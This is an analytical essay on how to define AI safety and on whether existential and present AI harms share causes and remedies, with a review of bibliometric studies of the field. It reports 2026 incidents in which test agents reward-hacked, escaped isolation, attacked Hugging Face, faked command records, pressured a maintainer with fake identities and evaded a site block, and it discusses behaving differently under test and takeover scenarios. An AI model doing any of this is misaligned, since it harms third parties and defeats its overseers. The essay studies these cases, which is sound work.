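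Some safety engineers want this breadth. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He wants it to cover harms ranging from social bias to physical accidents and to build on established methods from fields such as transport and healthcare. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats safety as an engineering effort and argues that AI safety should focus on the harms marginalized communities face now. The Engineering Conception can therefore cover a wide range of harms, even if its range of methods is narrow.

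The case for excluding licensing is weaker. The proposal would require developers to get a licence for any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such proposals among the projects that don't recognizably use engineering methods. But they also describe safety engineering as studying systems together with their social surroundings, and *Unsafe at any AUC* says that controls against failure may come from outside the model, as a licence does. System safety has long dealt with organisations as well as machines, so whether designing a licence counts as engineering depends on how much of that field the definition includes.

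Other engineers would exclude more from AI safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is not part of safety. A system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people, so checking that it meets their intentions tests requirements, not safety. On this view, much of the technical work on existential risk would not count as AI safety.

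The least expected result of the Safety Conception is that some research on a right to explanation falls outside AI safety, even though the subject is a standard topic in AI ethics, which the conception is supposed to welcome. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, researchers on "algorithmic recourse" might work out that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, so that the applicant can understand the refusal and perhaps challenge it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that such work doesn't necessarily aim to reduce future harm. If people are owed reasons even when a decision is correct and harmless, research on how to provide those reasons is about transparency for its own sake, so it isn't AI safety. The same research would count as AI safety if its aim were to catch errors.

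### What concept should we have?

Because the gap between manifest and operative concepts doesn't settle which concept to adopt, Harding and Kirk-Giannini turn to conceptual engineering, the practice of assessing concepts and trying to improve them. A conceptual engineer asks what people should mean by a term, given what they need it for. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

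One form of conceptual engineering is ameliorative inquiry, which Haslanger developed. The inquirer identifies the purposes a concept ought to serve and then revises the concept to serve them better. Feminist philosophers have used the method on categories such as gender and sexual orientation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a concept of AI safety two purposes:

- (A) It should explain what makes the central research programmes in AI safety parts of one field.
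- (B) It should help to reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

Purpose A keeps the new concept close to existing usage, since a definition that left out nearly everything people now call AI safety would describe a different subject. But the match need not be exact, because a good explanation of what unites the field might include some topics that researchers have ignored and exclude some that they have always counted as part of it.

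Purpose B rests on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that a field's boundaries indirectly affect how much harm AI does, by influencing research priorities and expert advice. They argue that the Safety Conception serves both purposes best, so they don't have to say which purpose should take priority if the two conflict.

### The argument from purpose A

The argument about the unity of the field runs as follows:

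1. A good concept of AI safety explains why the field's central research programmes belong together.
2. Those programmes have little in common on the surface. They include philosophical work on whether agents have reason to seek power and technical work on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs that a system was not built to handle.
3. The aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI unites them, as the Safety Conception says.
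4. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out a great deal of central work, because research on robustness, interpretability and training with human feedback concerns present systems as much as future ones.
5. The Engineering Conception leaves out central theoretical work, such as the argument about power.
6. Any other narrower definition would hide important connections between research programmes.
7. Any wider definition would let in projects that don't aim to reduce harm, and it is hard to see what would then unite the collection.

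They conclude that the Safety Conception serves purpose A best.

The argument depends on agreement about which programmes are central. A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that making image classifiers robust was never central, and that outsiders applied the name "AI safety" to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't answer by citing how many people call such work AI safety, because they hold that common usage may be mistaken. The mix of published papers does give them some support. If more than two-thirds of safety papers are about interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, a definition has to explain why those subjects belong.

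The Catastrophic Conception can explain some of that. Many people who study interpretability hope it will one day reveal whether a powerful system is deceiving its supervisors, and an experiment on a present model can contribute to that goal. But the definition excludes the same kind of work done for other reasons. Putting two nearly identical research projects in different fields is odd, which is a good reason to reject the Catastrophic Conception and also a reason to doubt the Safety Conception.

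### Membership by motive

Under the Safety Conception, a project's aim decides whether it is AI safety. Suppose one team studies how a language model stores facts because it wants to detect deception, and another does the same study out of curiosity. Only the first team is doing AI safety, even though both get the same results, which are equally useful for preventing harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make nearly the same complaint about the Catastrophic Conception, calling it gatekeeping to admit only researchers who connect their experiments to future systems. The Safety Conception admits more researchers by replacing "future catastrophe" with "harm", but a paper can still qualify by mentioning the right motive in its introduction.

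The problem also arises in practice. In Silva and Oduro's study, 37% of safety paper abstracts described no harm of any kind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so their map of the field depends partly on which reasons researchers chose to state.

Motives are also hard to judge consistently. Silva and Oduro had two language models decide whether a safety or ethics concern was central to a paper or a side note. The models agreed 85% of the time, but they judged the concern central in most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 on this question, compared with 0.91 on whether an abstract named Black communities. This gap may overstate how hard motives are to judge, since a different statistic put agreement on motive at 0.79,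 and a human reviewer sided with the study's main model in 29 of the models' 34 disagreements about it. Still, it seems easier to agree on a paper's topic than on its motive.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini could say that a project's aim is the use it serves, whatever its members intend. They do write that existing work "can be usefully viewed through the lens of harm prevention". But on this reading, almost any improvement in AI could count as safety research. A more accurate medical model, for example, harms fewer patients.

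A better fix would be to define the field by what it studies. Lin and colleagues treat AI safety as a property of a system, and Habli treats it as a condition of the people the system might harm. Under either definition, the field can be described as the study of safety and how to achieve it. Research on why classifiers misread stop signs would then count as AI safety research no matter who did it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could adopt this approach and keep their broad view of harm, so the objection from motive applies more to their wording than to their conclusion.

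### Too wide and too narrow

Even a repaired definition might be too broad to unite a field. Cars cause harm through crashes and exhaust fumes, and people who study brakes and people who study lung disease both want to reduce that harm, but this shared aim doesn't make them colleagues in a field of "car safety". The example of medicine supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini better, because the aim of treating illness helps unite surgeons with psychiatrists. However, doctors also share much of their training and a common knowledge of the human body. Whether researchers on different AI harms have anything similar depends on how far those harms share causes and remedies.

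The most relevant published discussion comes from safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, cite Harding and Kirk-Giannini but don't take a side. They borrow "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it to describe how ideas about harm expand over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression among children, but now includes milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work.

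Fearnley and Habli start from a traditional engineering definition, on which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Compared with that definition, both biased hiring and existential risk are additions to the meaning of "safety", which weakens any claim by either research community to the word's original meaning. It is a little strange, though, to treat existential risk as a new kind of harm, since death has always been central to safety engineering and extinction is the death of everyone. That description better fits existential catastrophes that would leave people alive but unable to shape their future.

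Fearnley and Habli see benefits in broadening the concept of safety, such as risk assessments that cover more of a system's effects, but warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach would make the concept meaningless in practice. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a 2023 summit declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun", and a journalist who asked people to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination. The comparison with an agency is limited, because an agency has a fixed staff and legal duties, while a research field can add specialists. More usefully, Fearnley and Habli suggest that even imperfect boundaries can help people assign responsibilities and choose suitable methods.

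The Safety Conception is narrower than this criticism implies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that it is trivial and point to research it excludes: work on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people whom AI systems have already harmed, and on transparency for its own sake. It also excludes research on how AI might improve political representation, because that would provide a benefit rather than prevent a harm.

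These exclusions are hard to apply. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list private concentration of power among the topics that "clearly" belong to AI safety, yet they say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm. They could mean that AI safety covers the bad effects of concentrated power but not whether anyone had a right to that power. But existential risk includes the permanent loss of human control over the future. Suppose an AI system took over and governed kindly. If losing self-government is a harm in itself, legitimacy belongs in AI safety. If it isn't, a kind takeover would not be a safety problem, which few people who study existential risk would accept.

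The Safety Conception also leaves out some of the field's critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety research generally takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Work that challenges these assumptions, such as an argument that no measurement can capture fairness, often belongs elsewhere. A conference organised on this basis could accept a paper that measures bias in hiring software and reject one arguing that the measurement misses the injustice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several disciplines, but that doesn't bring the critic's work into AI safety.

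Some people in AI ethics would therefore think they lose more than they gain from the broad definition. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, discusses a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen observed that even this speech "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". Researchers who care mainly about rights or power would have to present their subject as harm prevention to be heard.

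The claim that no definition wider than the Safety Conception could unite a field is also doubtful. "Research that aims to make AI good for people" is wider, since it includes benefits as well as harms, and it has a single aim. It may be far too wide to be useful, but that is a different objection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would need some further reason to limit the field to preventing harm.

### A new name for a new discipline

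If the argument from purpose A succeeds, "AI safety" should include work on every kind of harm. People who study existential risk could accept this and still start a discipline called AI existential safety. Purpose A gives Harding and Kirk-Giannini little basis for objecting, because it is about what unites the central programmes of AI safety, and the new discipline would have different central programmes. Its founders would not have to explain why work on the robustness of image classifiers belonged to it. They could say that it studies how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and how to prevent one, which explains what unites the field at least as clearly as the Safety Conception does for AI safety.

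The new discipline also would not have to compete with AI safety for projects, since a project can belong to several disciplines. A study of deception by language models could belong to both, much as a study of how a virus spreads can interest both virologists and epidemiologists.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI safety research includes work on both social and catastrophic harms, and that the researchers who do this work should therefore be better integrated. The argument from purpose A supports the first claim but is not enough to support the second, because a broad field can contain specialists who rarely need to work together. Their case against a new discipline must rest on the connections between large and small harms, and on the argument from purpose B that separation would leave people less safe.

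## Whether existential and present harms have the same causes and remedies

Writers including Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose four connections between small and large harms. Both kinds of harm might have the same technical cause, or the same remedy might work on both. A large harm might be a small one at greater scale, or it might result from many small ones adding up. Evidence for one of these connections often doesn't support the others. For example, heavy rain causes both damp walls and floods, but treating damp walls doesn't prevent floods.

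### The same technical cause

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, language models write hate speech and bomb-making instructions because they learned from text containing both. Knowing this shared cause has some practical use, since developers can search training data for either kind of passage and remove it.

But an ordinary bomb doesn't threaten humanity's existence. Instructions for a deadly pathogen are a closer comparison, and there the shared cause could matter less as models improve, because a capable enough model might work out a procedure that no document in its training data described. Training text also mainly explains what a model can tell people, while much of the worry about existential risk concerns what an AI agent will do on its own to reach a goal.

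In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) propose that AI systems' harmful actions, as well as their harmful text, have a common cause, which is that nobody knows how to design systems that reliably behave as intended. Both helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction. One of their examples is health system software that was meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because institutional racism had kept spending on Black patients low, it discriminated against them.

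Reward hacking is a similar fault, since the trained agent also does well on a measure that differs from what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main driver of the July 2026 break-in. It compares the incident to the behavior of an agent from about a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the course. A badly chosen measure of success therefore helps explain discrimination in a hospital, an agent's failure to finish a game and an attack on a company.

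This is good evidence of a shared cause, but that cause explains only why each system went wrong, not how much damage it could do. The hospital software ranked patients and did nothing to stop anyone from correcting the ranking. Explaining an AI takeover also requires explaining how a system could gain power and resist correction, and the hospital case doesn't help with that.

The other shared cause Brauner and Chan identify is competitive pressure combined with weak accountability. They say Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. They also cite the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding repayment. A tax authority has no competitors, so the Dutch case is evidence about accountability and the wish to save money. The same conditions could plausibly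 lead a company to release a much more dangerous system before testing it properly.

### The same remedy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research on robustness and interpretability isn't tied to one kind of risk. If so, its results might reduce both existential and present harms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives interpretability as an example. Researchers first developed interpretable models to reduce social harms, and that work evolved into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings. Researchers now apply it to existential risk.

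Stephen Casper makes a similar case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which replies to Paul Christiano's argument that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications. Casper gives three reasons for people concerned with existential safety to care about near-term applications:

- harms short of existential catastrophe matter in themselves;
- work on them produces tools and policies that people could adapt for higher stakes;
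- dismissing that work turns potential allies into critics.

The first is a reason to fund both kinds of work, even if they have nothing in common. The third depends on how people react, and one commenter predicted the opposite reaction. The commenter thought that the technology enthusiasts who build AI see many near-term researchers as "annoying scolds", so existential-safety researchers might gain influence by distancing themselves from those researchers.

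Only the second reason is about remedies, and Casper supports it with examples. Safe self-driving cars would require better methods for reliability and handling unfamiliar situations. Good recommender systems would have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want, which is also a central problem in alignment. Limiting the harm from AI weapons would require national and international law. Casper also thinks rules against discriminatory AI could create a bureaucracy that slows the release of dangerous systems.

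Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, are more cautious about which remedies will carry over. They describe the relation between present problems and existential safety in three claims:

1. AI systems in use today pose no existential risk, because their abilities and applications are too limited.
2. Today's systems do have safety problems, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and a solution that also works on more powerful systems could improve existential safety.
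3. Today's systems also raise ethical problems, such as unfairness and lack of accountability, which people often don't count as safety problems. These could become matters of existential safety if AI comes to have much more influence on the world.

The first claim dates from June 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. It might still be true, but the limits that Critch and Krueger gave as their reason have loosened so much that the claim would need a new argument to apply to the systems of 2026. The other two claims are conditional, so they have held up better.

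Critch and Krueger qualify the second claim by warning that a safety technique that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could give people "a false sense of security" and lead to existential problems later. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and finds that it almost always does. The company might then trust the same training in an agent that can run software for days, although nobody has tested whether the training affects what the agent does when no one has asked it for anything dangerous. Success in reducing the present harm would then make the larger one more likely.

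Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge the same gap. They say that justifying an experiment on a present model by its value for future ones requires assuming that the two are similar enough for the lesson to carry over. Methods for supervising models that produce only text might fail on other kinds of model, and findings about the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might not hold for its successors. They add that the assumption is more plausible in some cases than in others. The claim that existential and present harms have the same remedies therefore has to be assessed separately for each technique. Critch and Krueger consider it important to research which techniques will carry over, and that research seems to require knowing the present techniques well.

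Legal and institutional remedies depend less on how a system works. Brauner and Chan want public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for the study of social effects. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a model could test it for racial bias and for the ability to copy itself. The tests would differ and require some different expertise, but both would rely on the same right of access. But a rule made for present harms can fail to cover a larger danger. OpenAI built the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack for internal research and never intended to release it, so a law that requires checks before a product goes on sale would not have covered it.

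### The same harm at a larger scale

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers on AI's social effects already study. Their example is AI that permanently deprives people of political power by undermining democracy.

Research on misinformation is clearly relevant to how AI might help a lasting dictatorship take power. But if AI-made videos swing an election, the losers can still expose the fraud, change the law and win next time. The same fraud in fifty countries would be far worse, but people in all fifty could still correct it. The harm becomes existential only if the winners can block every later correction, as a dictatorship with AI surveillance might. Measuring how many voters a fake video deceives doesn't show whether a regime could make itself that durable, and historians of dictatorship may know more about that than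 either AI community.

The argument applies less well to extinction. A scandal a thousand times the size of the Dutch one would be a humanitarian disaster, but the software would still only be producing risk scores, not taking over the government that used it.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh describes how ordinary harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if none of them is existential on its own. Under her accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, which treats existential risk from AI as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

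Her example of the decisive route is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use. It has access to the world's factories, supply chains and energy grids, and each resource it takes makes the next one easier to take. People have no effective way to intervene, and the system fills the world with paperclips and leaves no one alive.

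Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In it, by 2035, people can hardly tell real recordings from fakes, and propagandists exploit this to inflame existing divisions. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Governments watch citizens so closely that people censor themselves and lose trust in institutions. Automated trading and deceptive financial products make markets fragile.

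In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover. Many AI systems contribute by affecting different parts of society, and damage in one part worsens the damage in others, without any single system planning it.

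Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a crisis could spread but not why recovery would be impossible, and most of the pandemic's economic disruption was temporary. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity an advantage because it makes the model more realistic. She accepts that the hypothesis needs more support and proposes computer simulations to provide it.

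Simulations might also show which present harms contribute most to existential risk. The worst events in her scenario are a cyberattack on several continents, the development of biological weapons and a series of wars, all of which security specialists already worry about. Discriminatory profiling plays a smaller part, and a modeller could remove it to see whether the collapse still happened. Until someone runs such simulations, the accumulative hypothesis shows that present harms could contribute to existential risk, but not that reducing a particular one would lower that risk much.

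Kasirzadeh concludes that it is "epistemically unsound" to treat social and existential risks as separate subjects, but she recommends different remedies for the two routes. The decisive route may require strict central control, with international agreements like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, while the accumulative route requires a network of local and regional bodies that monitor AI's effects. She wants one approach to governance that covers both, but it would still need people with quite different skills.

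### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a real case that both sides can argue about, whereas paperclip maximisers and collapses in 2035 are imaginary. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

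*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work by three outside investigators at OpenAI for METR, which tests advanced AI systems. When agents attacked Hugging Face, they already had a method for getting the answers to their test, which they had found within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But they had read about the test online and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had solved each problem in the intended way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, although early news stories said that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the problems were solved, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

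Google, Meta and Anthropic have had incidents too, which they traced to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents.

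### Systems that behave differently when tested

Most safety testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. Existential-risk researchers fear that an advanced AI system might also behave better during tests, without anyone programming it to, because it had worked out that doing so would help it reach its goals. Hiring software that only scores applications doesn't pose this problem, so an auditor can probably find out how it treats real applications by submitting invented ones.

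The July incident shows that researchers can now study part of this problem in existing models. The agents reasoned about how the scorer worked and acted on their conclusions, behavior that OpenAI calls "metagaming". Cotra reports that in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Most of these attempts were small and fairly obvious. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not a person, but some of their attempts also altered records that the investigators were reading.

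These agents misbehaved during the test, so the incident can't show whether a model would hide bad intentions until its developers released it. Researchers could study that by giving a model the same task with and without signs that someone was grading it, then comparing the results. A model that recognised the experiment could behave the same way in both cases, so finding no difference would be weak evidence of safety.

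A case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 also makes it hard to blame misbehaviour in tests on a model's belief that nothing in them is real. The UK's AI Security Institute had given the model a simulated network to break into. The model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic had great difficulty stopping the attack, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. The company says newer models are less likely to do this.

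### Supervisors less able than the system

Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that training with human feedback depends on people finding it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The method fails when people can't recognise a good answer, for example if a system designs a drug by reasoning that no chemist can follow. Biased hiring software is usually a simpler case, because investigators can understand its decisions well enough to compare how it treats different groups.

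One proposed solution is "debate", in which a second AI system, often a copy of the first, challenges an answer and a person decides which side argued better. To test such methods on existing models, researchers use "sandwiching", which needs a model whose ability lies between that of its supervisor and that of an expert. For instance, a law student might supervise a model that answers tax questions, with a tax specialist stepping in only afterwards to mark the answers. If the student can get correct answers from a model that knows more than she does, the method has worked. Researchers hope that a method that works here will also work where no expert exists, but they can't test this with sandwiching.

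Supervision is already failing in simpler ways. In one of four cases described in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a government website blocked an OpenAI model, which kept trying until it had downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model graded the work but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access. In October 2026, a model OpenAI had assigned to check an evaluation tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results.

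Bengio has suggested that undetected cheating during training may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. If a scorer overlooks successful cheating, it rewards the model, and training then makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's review fits this hypothesis. The company found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

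None of this shows that the graders were less able than the models they graded. A grader that checks only for correct answers will miss a break-in no matter how capable it is, and developers can fix that by having it check conduct too. Existential-risk researchers describe a different problem, in which a careful supervisor could read the full record and still be unable to tell whether the work was sound. Researchers can only approximate that problem with present models, as in sandwiching. In a thread archived by The Code, one of the July investigators said that overseeing AI systems was difficult and looked likely to get harder.

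### Failures that nobody can learn from

Air travel became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and airlines could change their practices before the next one. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could do this. Researchers also can't measure how often such catastrophes happen or test a remedy on a sample of them, as they can with biased hiring. They have to learn from lesser failures, which may not resemble an existential catastrophe.

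This difficulty applies mainly to the decisive route. On the accumulative route, people could study and correct most of the earlier harms in the ordinary way, and only the final collapse would come too late for people to learn from it.

The incidents of 2026 gave researchers many lesser failures to study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that outsiders should investigate each one to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

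A failure is useful as a lesson only if people learn from it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the company dealt with a related outage in early July, the people in charge didn't know what that activity meant and cleared the agents' message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July.

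Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might try harder, and a company might also conceal its problems. The disclosures since then are partial evidence against her view, because the public now knows of many more incidents. But OpenAI discovered some of them months after they happened, which suggests that even agents without a careful plan to hide can go unnoticed for a long time.

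### How each side could classify the break-in

Cotra treats the attack as a step towards the catastrophe that existential-risk researchers fear. She writes that, compared with the reward hacking that companies had disclosed six months earlier, it "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size might motivate agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually take control of its work. By that point, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

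The 50% figure is an impression rather than a measurement. It refers to the agents' tendencies, such as cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and nobody knows how far these would have to develop before a takeover became possible. Her scenario also requires a company to keep missing the intruders as their operation grows. One reader asked how AI systems would take over, and doubted that most of the obvious means would be available within six months. Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI system that misbehaves, as in July, from a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

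Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, rejects talk of rogue machines. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomy suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its products look powerful. The social scientist Hannes Cools similarly says in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that people chose to switch off safeguards and that the system followed the instructions in its prompt.

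Khlaaf and Cools are right that OpenAI made the attack possible, but the agents' instructions don't fully explain it. In written reasoning that OpenAI has published, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of the task. Poor isolation let the agents reach Hugging Face, and a tendency to pursue a score by any available means helps explain why they attacked it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI similarly called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

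The company responded with both kinds of remedy. It took ordinary security measures, isolating its test environments more strictly and limiting internet access. It also set stricter alignment requirements and used more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. Better isolation alone would have stopped this attack, if Khlaaf is right, but it would not have reduced the models' tendency to cheat.

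Courts may not need to choose between the two classifications. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. A court could rule on those allegations, and on who should pay for the damage, without deciding whether AI might end humanity.

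## How separate the research communities already are

If large and small harms from AI share some causes and remedies, the people who study them have a reason to work together. Four quantitative studies from 2025 and 2026 indicate how often they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the subjects of safety papers, and Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) scored how much each field's papers discuss the other field. Silva and Oduro classified almost 70,000 conference papers by subject.

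The researchers each had to decide what a safety paper was, and they decided differently.

| Study | Papers | Where the safety papers came from | What made a paper "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | Two academic databases and citations from 11 influential papers | A form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stated need for safe AI |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Words from a list of 114, after a language model had removed irrelevant papers |
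| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,555 | The 2025 collection, plus work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers | The same criteria as in 2025 |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model's judgment, using a definition about highly capable systems |

### What counts as a safety paper

In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh challenge the belief that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. Their database search required one of three safety words, a term for AI, and a word related to a stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". The search found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations added 117. After reading them, they kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk.

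The largest group, noise and outliers, covers problems such as the typical one of training an image classifier when some of the training pictures are mislabeled. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes theoretical arguments about malevolent or superintelligent AI and work on agents that rewrite their own code.

The search word "robust" probably explains part of this result. Statisticians call a method robust if a few bad data points have little effect on it, so a search for the word finds a lot of research on noise and outliers. The review's second test should have excluded purely statistical papers, because it required papers to state a need for safe AI. The search alone is therefore unlikely to explain the breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found, but their ranking of the eight risks is a poor guide to how safety researchers spend their time. A simple check would be to repeat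 the count without the papers found only through "robust".

They also excluded papers specific to one narrow application, which had the opposite effect because it probably removed many studies of hiring software or medical tools. They searched in November 2023, before most of the recent conference research on safety existed. More than four-fifths of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020–2025 appeared in 2024 or 2025.

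Silva and Oduro's narrower definition of AI safety covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under this definition, a study of attacks on a chatbot counts as safety, while a study of similar attacks on an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability, a separate class. They chose this definition because it resembles the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action.

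The choice makes a large difference. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27% of those labeled safety. They put most of the remaining "safety" papers under reliability or general machine learning. So the two studies count largely the same people as ethics researchers, but largely different people as safety researchers.

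### Who writes papers with whom

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a co-authorship network, which links researchers who have written a paper together, homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group.

Suppose there are ten links among safety and ethics researchers. Five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80%. The figure for each group is lower because the two links between groups count in both groups' totals. Five of the seven links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (71%), and three of the five involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (60%).

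Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the share of co-author links that stay within a group, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The groups are of similar size, so only about half of the links would have stayed within a group if researchers had picked co-authors without regard to field. Researchers therefore strongly prefer co-authors from their own field, but the separation is some way from complete, since more than a quarter of the links covered by the safety figure lead to an ethics researcher.

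Another result from the same study makes the communities look much less separate. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by how many of its keywords matched their safety list and how many matched their ethics list. A paper with matches from only one list was "pure", and any other paper was "mixed". They scored each author the same way across all their papers. To keep the network usable, they analysed only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed.

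The published percentages suggest that the 83% of links within a group was calculated without a separate category for links to mixed authors, which would explain how half of the researchers could have mixed profiles. For every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, the 73.5% figure implies about 277 links between safety authors, and the 68.2% figure implies about 214 between ethics authors. These three types of link alone reproduce the published total, since 491 of the 591 are within a group (83.1%). The same calculation works equally well for the homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller give for their network of papers.

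Roytburg and Miller therefore seem either to have left mixed authors out of the calculation or to have assigned each one to a side. The first possibility better fits their description of the figure as covering authors who work exclusively on one side. If it is right, the 83.1% covers fewer than half of the authors in the network and omits the people most likely to connect the two fields. If mixed authors were instead assigned to sides, a link "within safety" could join two people who have both also written about ethics.

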